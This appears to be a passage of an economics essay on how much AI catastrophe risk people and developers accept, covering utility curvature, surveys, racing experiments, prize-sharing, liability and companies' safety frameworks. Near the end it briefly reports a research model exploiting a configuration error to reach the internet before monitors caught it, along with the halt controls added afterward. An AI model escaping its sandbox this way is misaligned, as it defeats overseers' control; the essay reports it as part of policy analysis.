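Jones's model predicts a particular elasticity for each curvature. In the model, a year of life is worth u(c) / u′(c) in dollars. When consumption rises by 1%, u(c) rises by 1/v per cent, where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and u′(c) falls by gamma per cent. So

income elasticity = γ + 1/v

If v is 6, the elasticity should be about 1.2 under logarithmic utility and about 2.2 with a gamma of 2. Jones does not propose this test, but it follows from his formula.

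Three sets of estimates show how far the results vary. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviewed more than 60 studies of pay for fatal risks in ten countries. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys that ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (Costa and Kahn) estimated the value of life in the United States at ten-year intervals. The last two columns keep v at 6.

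| Evidence | Income elasticity | Implied gamma | Value of a year of life if income doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Aldy, pay for fatal risks | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 4.2 to 4.5 |
| Masterman and Viscusi, richer countries | 0.55 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Masterman and Viscusi, poorer countries | 1.0 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Costa and Kahn, United States over time | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 8.5 to 9.7 |
| Prediction of logarithmic utility | 1.2 | 1 | 6.7 |
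| Prediction of gamma 2 | 2.2 | 2 | 13 |

All of these estimates are closer to the prediction of logarithmic utility than to that of gamma 2. The lower ones imply that extra consumption loses value even more slowly than under logarithmic utility, and that richer people should accept more risk for a given percentage gain. (One exception is a study of Taiwan by Hammitt, Liu and Liu, *Survival Is a Luxury Good* (2000), which found an elasticity of 2 to 3.)

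There are fewer high estimates, but they deserve extra weight here because they follow a whole society as it gets richer, which is the change Jones models. Studies that compare people in a single year have to use that year's income, a noisy measure of how rich someone is, and this noise pushes the estimated elasticity towards zero. Another problem with these studies is that people who mind danger less may choose the dangerous jobs. Comparisons over time make it hard to isolate the effect of wealth, because Americans in 1980 were richer than in 1940 but also lived longer and had different laws and jobs. Five points in time are too few to separate these causes.

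Hammitt and Robinson (2011) show in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* that neither a low nor a high elasticity works well across very different incomes. At an elasticity of 0.5, someone who lives on $1,000 a year would value their life at about $1.6 million, or 1,600 years of consumption, compared with 250 years for the average American. A high elasticity can make the value of a poor person's life too low, below their lifetime consumption.

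Jones's curve has that second fault at a gamma of 2. Its utility falls to zero at one seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year, which implies that anyone poorer would be better off dead. More than half of the world's people live on less than that, and they plainly don't think they would be better off dead. Under logarithmic utility, the zero point is about $100 a year. A single curve with a gamma of 2 therefore cannot describe both rich and poor people. A gamma of 2 could still be right for incomes above today's American average if curvature increases with wealth, but Masterman and Viscusi find that the elasticity is lower in richer countries, which suggests the opposite.

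### Other estimates of curvature

Economists can also estimate gamma without looking at danger. Raj Chetty, in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006), estimated it from people's working hours. If extra consumption lost value very quickly, people who got a pay rise would work much less, because they would have little use for the additional money. Dozens of studies find no such drop. Chetty concluded that gamma is probably about 1 and almost certainly below 2.

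*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) compared income with reported happiness in more than 50 countries and estimated the elasticity of marginal utility at 1.26. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2019) combined several methods and estimated it at 1.5.

Questions about risky income give much higher numbers. Robert Barsky and colleagues (1997) asked more than 11,000 older Americans to imagine a job with equal chances of doubling their income for life or cutting it by a third. Someone with a gamma of 2 would be indifferent between taking and refusing the job. About two thirds refused even when the possible cut was only a fifth, which implies a gamma above 3.7. Estimates from studies of investors vary in a similar way. *Relative Risk Aversion* (2022), a review of about 1,000 estimates by Ali Elminejad, Tomas Havranek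 and Zuzana Irsova, puts the average gamma at 1 in general economic research and between 2 and 7 in finance, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

One reason for the disagreement is that gamma measures both how much less a rich person gains from an extra dollar than a poor person does and how much people dislike uncertainty. A family with a mortgage may refuse Barsky's gamble because they would lose their home after a pay cut, even if they would greatly enjoy a doubled income. Most people also dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. These reasons for refusing a gamble are not much help in estimating how good life would be at ten times today's income, which is what Jones's model needs. The studies of hours and happiness come closer to measuring that, and they suggest a gamma between 1 and 1.5, roughly the value implied by Costa and Kahn's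 elasticity.

Putting these values into Jones's formula for a single gamble makes his planner considerably bolder.

| Curvature (gamma) | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |

Utility still has an upper limit when gamma is 1.26, so the case for caution holds, but it is weaker. The evidence cannot rule out a gamma of exactly 1, at which utility has no upper limit. It also comes only from incomes that people have actually had, so it cannot resolve Trammell's objection about goods that do not exist yet.

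### Larger stakes in the laboratory

Charles Holt and Susan Laury tested whether people become more cautious when the stakes rise. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), each participant made ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries had a 10% chance of the higher payoff in the first choice, and this chance rose by ten percentage points with each choice. A person who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one. Holt and Laury paid each participant for one of the ten choices, picked at random.

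They then multiplied all the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90. At the largest scale, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. With the original payoffs, people chose the safe lottery about five times out of ten on average. This rose to about six when the stakes were 20 times larger, and to about seven when they were 50 or 90 times larger, though fewer than 20 people faced each of those two largest scales. When the large payoffs were hypothetical, the average stayed at about five. Critics pointed out that everyone had faced the small stakes first, so Holt and Laury ran new sessions in 2005 without that order and again found more caution with large real payoffs.

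A larger prize from AI improves only the good outcome, which raises the cutoff under the basic rule. Holt and Laury's experiment raised the worst payoff along with the best, so its results don't contradict this or show that a larger prize from AI should make people more cautious.

The results are also weak evidence about the curvature of utility over a lifetime's consumption. Someone who chose the safe lottery seven times at the largest scale gave up $76 in expected winnings on the seventh choice to reduce uncertainty. A person with a gamma of 2 who consumed $40,000 a year should have given up no more than about 60 cents. People evidently treat a laboratory prize as separate from the rest of their money. The experiment also differs from a gamble with death because people who lose a laboratory bet are still alive to enjoy their money and try again.

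The difference between real and hypothetical stakes matters more for AI because nobody can run a real experiment on accepting a risk of extinction, so all the direct evidence comes from hypothetical questions. If people are more cautious when the stakes are real, as they are in laboratory experiments, they would accept less risk from a real launch than they say they would in surveys.

### Accepted risk and social benefit

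Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, used accident records to estimate how much risk society accepts. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the yearly benefit per person, which he estimated from what people spent on an activity or earned from it. He concluded that accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about a thousand times the risk for ten times the benefit. He also found that people accept risks about a thousand times higher when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them.

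A cubic relationship is much steeper than the basic rule, under which a tenfold gain justifies at most about ten times the risk. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the result depended heavily on how they handled a few rough estimates, so the cubic relationship is too unreliable to treat as a law of behaviour.

Even a reliable pattern in accident records would show only what risks people had put up with, perhaps without knowing about them or having a say. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues therefore surveyed 76 people connected with the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, who rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Their ratings showed little relation between existing risks and benefits, and they thought most of the risks were too high. But they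 said they would accept more risk from activities with larger benefits. They also wanted stricter limits for unfamiliar or dreaded dangers, and an AI catastrophe fits that description.

Benefits can also change how large people think a risk is. Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues found in 2000 that telling people about a technology's benefits tended to make them judge it less risky, even though they were given no information about its risks. Ratings of AI have a similar pattern. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated the scenario in which humans can no longer control AI at 57% on risk and minus 24% on benefit, on scales where zero is neutral. A developer who is enthusiastic about the prize may therefore underestimate the risk and take on more of it without deciding to tolerate more.

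### What chance of catastrophe people accept from AI

The closest thing to a direct measurement for AI is an Australian survey of 933 people, which University of Queensland researchers ran in late 2025. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years, according to *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026).

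Bostrom's simplest formula gives 33% as the highest acceptable risk of extinction when the only prize is twenty extra years of life. Someone who refuses a 1% risk for those years must think extinction is at least 50 times as bad as the formula assumes, or 18 times as bad if they discount future years at 3%. If respondents took "catastrophe" to mean something milder than extinction, they were even less willing to accept risk than these figures imply. The answer also supports Häggström's guess that most people would not accept even a 1% risk, although his guess was about a prize of living to 1,000.

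About 80% of the same respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. People who wanted only to live long enough to enjoy an enormous prize should oppose the ten-year delay, because at today's death rate their chance of doing so would be 95% if developers launched now and about 92% after the delay. Most Australians evidently care about something else, such as their children or the lives they already have.

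No single cutoff for acceptable risk fits all these answers. Noetel also reports that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which he puts at a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight. Yet half did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe when the question named large benefits, so at least 44% of the sample gave both answers. Either the benefits enormously increased the risk they would accept, or people answer each question separately without a stable number in mind. Noetel describes only one package of benefits, so the survey measures how cautious people are but not whether a larger prize would make them accept more risk. Testing this would require offering different prizes to randomly chosen groups and asking people in each group for the highest risk they would accept.

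Pollsters have asked Americans about the trade-off without naming a probability. Public First polled Americans online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported the results in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) ("Poll: most Americans believe the risk of AI destroying humanity is real"). To make AI safer, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries, while 37% would accept risk to keep the lead. In the same poll, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced systems and 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

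In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans rejected the view that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) found that 35% of 1,000 adults agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks and 37% disagreed. Nearly half of almost 52,000 Americans surveyed by Anthropic (2026) put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, making it the most common choice. This matters because longer lives justify more risk than money does in Jones's model.

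### Why people who build AI might accept more

People who work at AI companies expect a much larger prize than the public does. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, including Jones, asked Anthropic staff and American adults mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to a Korean summary (*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026). Among staff, 91% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The researchers also fed each person's answers into an economic model, which gave a median growth rate for the American economy in 2030 of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

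The survey did not ask how much risk anyone would accept. But Jones's single-gamble formula shows how much the two groups could differ in the risk they accept because of their different expectations, even if they had identical values. The next table assumes that growth would continue at these rates forever.

| Curvature (gamma) | Cutoff at the public's expected growth | Cutoff at the staff's expected growth |
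|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 19% | 50% |
| 1.26 | 10% | 21% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 5.7% |

At the curvature that the happiness data suggest, Anthropic's staff would accept about twice as much risk as the public, only because they expect a larger benefit from success. A developer who seems reckless to outsiders may therefore share their attitude to risk but expect more from AI.

People who work in AI may also differ from the public in their attitudes to risk. *Support for AI Development* (2024) uses a daily survey of Americans, who rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Support for developing AI rises steadily with that rating. If willingness to take risks also draws people into the AI industry, its staff would accept more risk than the public even if both groups had the same expectations. The survey covers the general public, though, so it cannot show whether that happens.

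Expertise alone does not make people want faster AI development. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI. Even the median is five times the risk that half of the Australians refused. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

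## Evidence on bigger prizes in contests and on sharing the prize

Wage data and surveys show how people weigh a danger when they have no rival to beat. The race models predict that competitors take more risks as the gap between winning and losing widens, even if they dislike danger. If so, narrowing the gap should make AI development safer. Nobody can test this directly by varying the prize for building superintelligence, so the evidence comes from sport and from games people play for small sums.

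### Prize gaps and crashes in motor racing

In stock-car racing, promoters announce the prize money in advance, and it varies from race to race. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 of the 29 races in the 1990 season of NASCAR, the main American stock-car series. They measured the prize gap as the difference between the average winnings of the top 20 drivers and those of the other drivers. This gap ranged from about $8,000 to about $22,000. They measured danger by the number of caution laps, which drivers run at reduced speed while crews clear debris from the track. The average race had nearly 40 caution laps.

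Across the 28 races, the number of caution laps had no overall relationship with the prize gap. Becker and Huselid found a pattern only when they split the races at a gap of about $14,000, one standard deviation above the average. Each extra $1,000 was associated with about 4.5 more caution laps above that point, an increase of over 10%, and about 5.5 fewer below it. Wider gaps also improved drivers' performance, but only up to about the average gap, so the widest gaps seem to have added danger without improving driving further.

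This evidence is fragile. All but three races had a gap between $8,000 and $13,000, so the evidence for an increase in danger comes from three races at most. Becker and Huselid left out the Daytona race because its prize money was so much larger, and including it weakens the effect considerably. The opposite effect at smaller gaps is also hard to believe, because it implies that raising the gap from $8,000 to $13,000 would remove 27 caution laps, or about 70% of the average. Races differ in much more than their prizes, and 28 races are too few to separate the causes.

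Later research on sport provides more evidence about rank than about money. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, found that NASCAR drivers take more risks when more competitors are in a position to overtake them. Researchers writing in the business-school magazine INSEAD Knowledge counted 506 Formula One collisions among 193,395 pairings of drivers between 1970 and 2014. The collisions tended to involve drivers of equal status. Greve, who studies organisations, adds that such collisions are especially common near the top of the championship and late in the season, when the stakes are highest.

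Weightlifters declare the weight they will attempt, so researchers can observe the risk they choose as well as the result. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found in 2012 that lifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. This fits Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a state slightly behind its enemy is the most likely to gamble.

None of these contests can show how people behave when a catastrophe would also kill the winner. A driver who crashes usually loses the race, so even the most ambitious driver has a reason to be careful, and most of the other drivers carry on. But holding back from a dangerous AI launch doesn't protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by a rival that goes ahead. Evidence from sport may therefore understate how reckless AI developers would be. However, a developer who might kill billions of people has a moral reason for restraint that few athletes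 have.

### A technology race for two pounds

Experimenters can control the prize, which researchers who study real contests usually can't. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) review earlier contest experiments in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and report that people often take more risks when a contest is closer to winner-takes-all or when they are unlikely to win. Few of those experiments involved repeated choices between safety and speed, so the two researchers designed one that did.

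In their online game, 340 people completed a race in pairs, each playing a company pursuing "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

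Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Under the game's rules, two players in the 90% group could expect about 7 points each if both always chose Unsafe, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. But mutual safety was hard to sustain, because a single Unsafe choice was enough to win a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe. That choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback and raised the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

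The opponent's behaviour mattered more than the size of the risk. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same roughly doubled. Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe behaviour is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was statistically significant in only some analyses, and it applied when both players had just chosen Safe. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The findings about rivals and race position all came from exploratory analyses, after the data failed to support the researchers' original hypotheses.

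The prize was 100 points in every group, so the experiment can't show whether larger prizes make people more reckless. The setback affected only the winner, so a player could stay safe by losing. An experiment closer to the AI race would vary what the loser gets and wipe out both players' earnings if the winner's technology failed.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games about AI. Races emerged between companies, between state-backed companies and directly between states, and players found it very hard to cooperate. In one scenario, poor safety at a country's leading firm can provoke an armed attack by a rival state. The players don't stand to gain a fortune or lose their lives, so the games are mainly evidence of how they expect leaders to behave.

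### Half the prize or an even chance of all of it

Rivals who understand the danger of racing might agree to share the prize instead. If well-being has a ceiling, half of an enormous prize is worth almost as much as all of it.

Suppose two evenly matched rivals each have the utility function with a gamma of 2, which is 7 − 1/c when present consumption is 1. If they race, each has an even chance of consuming 100 and otherwise stays at 1. Those outcomes have utilities of 6.99 and 6, so racing is worth 6.495. If they share the prize, each is certain to consume 50, which is worth 6.98. Sharing is therefore better even if racing adds no risk of catastrophe. If utility instead equals consumption, racing is worth 50.5 and sharing is worth 50, which is almost the same.

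The next table shows how much certain consumption would be as good as the race.

| Utility | As good as an even chance of 100 | As good as an even chance of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to consumption | 50.5 | 5,000.5 |
| Gamma 1 (logarithmic) | 10 | 100 |
| Gamma 1.26 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| Gamma 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

A bigger prize makes a winner-takes-all race more dangerous, but it also makes an agreement to share the prize easier to accept. Under logarithmic utility, a rival with an even chance of winning should settle for 10% of a prize of 100, but for only 1% of a prize of 10,000. If relative risk aversion (gamma) is 2, a certain doubling of consumption is at least as good as an even chance of any fortune, however large.

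Even a firm that was sure to win would have little reason to risk death for the other half of the prize. If gamma is 2 and death is assigned a utility of zero, the firm should accept at most an extra 0.14% risk of death to raise its consumption from 50 to 100. This limit rises to 6.5% under logarithmic utility and 50% if utility equals consumption.

Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that rivals should prefer a guaranteed share of the resources a superintelligence could provide to a gamble for all of them, because the resources would be so vast that a small share would satisfy most people's wants. He suggested that companies promise in advance to distribute profits above some very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, to all of humanity. Such a promise costs a company almost nothing while the company has little chance of ever earning that much.

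The argument's weakness is that it concerns consumption, while some racers want to be first, to be in control or to see their ideology prevail. Suppose a government values a world run on its own principles at 1 and its rival's rule at 0, the same as extinction. It values joint control at only 0.4 because it expects endless quarrels. An even chance of winning is worth 0.5, so the government would race even at a risk of extinction of up to 20%, however rich the prize.

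But parts of such a conflict can be divided. Two states can't both be supreme, but they could guarantee each other's survival and each keep control of its own territory, which would make losing much less frightening. Sharing can also appeal to people with unlimited ambitions. A founder who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible might value resources in direct proportion to their amount, as in the table's first row. For that founder, the race for 100 is only 1% better than an equal share, so even a 1% risk of catastrophe from racing would make sharing the better choice.

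### How much sharing would slow a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories that compete for a prize but keep some value even if they lose. The next table restates its results in terms of what each loser gets relative to the winner. The second row is the paper's baseline.

| What each loser gets relative to the winner | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
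|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 81% |
| 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 8% | 49% |
| 100% | 0.3% | 12% |

In this model, partial sharing lowers the risk a great deal. But equal payoffs still leave a 12% risk, twice as much as a common rule on research would, because each laboratory ignores most of the harm its speed does to the others. Halving the advantage of arriving early, for example by making it easier for customers to switch to a later product, lowers the risk from 75% to 49% without any sharing. These numbers again start from the AI Futures Project's 75% risk, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size.

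Small shares have less effect in Tan's model. In the earlier example, the AI is 80% likely to be safe and a catastrophe costs each player ten times the launch cost. Giving the loser 10% of the AI's value raises the racer's launch point only from 1.25 to 1.6 times the launch cost, and a 25% share raises it to 2.5. The racer's launch point matches the planner's 6.25 only if the loser gets 40%. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, matching the planner requires giving the loser 49%.

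If the value were split exactly equally, neither player would ever launch, because each could collect half of it and leave the other to bear the launch cost. Tan regards some excess delay as a useful margin of safety, but anyone who expects AI to save millions of lives would count that delay as a serious loss.

### Promises to share

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed Bostrom's suggestion in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), which proposes that companies commit to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Tan treats such a clause as a way to share the prize between rivals, but donations to the whole world do little to make losing more attractive to the losing company. In Tan's example, giving half of the AI's value to charity delays the launch only as much as giving a quarter to the rival. If the founders care about the charity, giving to it may hardly reduce their desire to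 win.

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received about 26% of the company. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Both arrangements could spread the benefits of AI widely, but they don't compensate a rival for losing.

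Owning part of a competitor raises the point at which each player launches. Court filings that became public in March 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic. If both players in Tan's example owned 14% of each other, each would launch at 1.7 instead of 1.25. Larger stakes would raise it further, but they would also weaken ordinary competition over price and quality, so competition authorities might object.

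States have tried to share a future prize before. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed a common heritage and provided for sharing the revenue from them. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining outside the convention's system. China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, partly to spread AI's benefits to poorer countries. That could help those countries considerably, but China and the United States could still fear losing to each other just as much.

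The main joint commitment by American developers in 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not change the prize. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* explains that the accord is a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed.

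Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that windfall clauses and liability both need an enforcer with coercive power, which does not exist at the global level. This problem is worst where sharing matters most, since a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that would help laboratories share computing power and data, charge them for the danger created by the resulting speed-up, and spend the fees on safety research. In the model, this eventually ends the incentive to launch at a loss, provided that the research does not also make AI more capable. But the fee rises in proportion to the harm a catastrophe would cause, while the laboratories' gain from a deal does not. If the catastrophe were extinction, the correct fee would probably be too high for any laboratory to join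 voluntarily.

### Liability when nobody is left to pay

Private liability narrows the gap between winner and loser by making a dangerous launch cost the launcher more than the rival. In Tan's winner-takes-all case, a developer whose AI proves unsafe must lose an extra sum equal to the catastrophe's cost to both players. In the example, that sum is 20 times the launch cost. Tan concedes that no company or government could put up enough money to cover a global catastrophe, and the formula counts only the two players' losses.

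A penalty that applies only after extinction deters nobody, because no court would be left to impose it. The threat of bankruptcy also adds no deterrent for a founder who expects to die in the catastrophe. Liability starts to fail in much smaller disasters too, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it.

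Tan therefore wants developers to pay before anything goes wrong. They would deposit money with an independent custodian and forfeit it if they launched without an outside safety certificate, whether or not the AI turned out to be dangerous. The deposit can be smaller than Tan's formula implies, because the formula is for a penalty that developers pay only when the AI is unsafe. In the example, a certain loss of 4 times the launch cost deters a developer as much as a 20% chance of losing 20 times the launch cost. The scheme depends on the certifier, because a developer that obtained a certificate for a dangerous system would keep its deposit.

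Tan also argues that developers cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so liability for smaller disasters should discourage fatal ones too. This works to the extent that the same precautions prevent both. European law is moving towards broader liability for ordinary harm. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and provides compensation for harms such as death, injury and damaged property. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. However, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

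The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed going further, with punitive damages for survivable accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. But at $10 million per life, killing everyone alive would be a loss of about $80,000 trillion. If one accident of this kind in a thousand led to extinction, the developer would have to pay about $80 trillion for each survivable one, far more than any company is worth.

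## Whether developers' and governments' written limits have moved

Courts can't punish a company after an extinction, so any limit on that risk has to apply beforehand. For now, AI companies write most of these limits themselves. Since 2023 the leading developers have published frameworks describing which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards or stop. The prize has grown in that time. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from about $100 million at the end of 2023 to about $14 billion in February 2026. If larger prizes make developers accept more risk, their limits should have loosened.

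Some written limits have loosened and others have tightened, but hardly any contain a number that would show by how much. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, finds capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. These thresholds describe things a model can do, such as helping a novice to make a known biological weapon. They stay fixed when the expected benefits grow, but they only determine when a company needs safeguards. Companies mostly use words such as "acceptable" or "adequate" to describe how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place.

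### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards at each new level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy did not relax this requirement for more valuable models. The main exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

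The October 2024 version kept the promise but added a broader exception in a footnote. If a rival was passing a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then be adding little risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors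 are blazing ahead".

The rewrite also made benefits part of the decision. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. The policy doesn't specify how large a benefit would justify a given risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the honesty of the change but concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments.

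Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clearly leads everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

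Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which firms in the race models have the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

Other parts of the policy became stricter. If the argument that rivals pose similar risks is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report. In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to demand an outside review. Anthropic is therefore freer to proceed than before, but must explain its decision more fully when it does.

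A company can also move a limit by redefining the threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research would not count as crossed if AI greatly sped up the work but overall progress stayed constant because other factors were slowing it down. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been difficult to define. That may well be right, but a model could now make research work much faster without triggering the company's strictest promises.

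### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) describes it as a 27-page document for scoring each model's risk in several categories. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards, and would not develop one further if it still scored above "high".

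The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced those scores with two capability thresholds. Before release, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

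An internal committee judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the final decision. The factors listed for the committee to consider are the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models, but not benefits. It is hard to tell whether the second version is looser than the first, because "medium" and "sufficiently minimized" could describe the same level of risk or very different levels.

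The clause on rivals is a clearer change. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared.

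Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would allow OpenAI to drop to 51%. The condition about overall risk might require much stronger safeguards than that, depending on how much the two models' risks overlap, which OpenAI judges for itself.

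OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, the point at which the framework's strictest rule would apply.

### When the limits began to bind

The first real test came in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the breach. In August it paused some development for two weeks, its first pause over safety, according to Fortune (2026).

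OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By November, OpenAI had given the same rating to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Reaching the threshold led to a short pause and stronger safeguards but did not end development. This is consistent with the 2025 text, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

Events that August make it harder to say which way OpenAI was moving. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework while the framework was constraining it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes.

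OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to reach the internet. It also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI described its new rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now trains models without live internet access, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before staff can use the model and again before release. A control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that system fails, the output of the most capable research models also stops.

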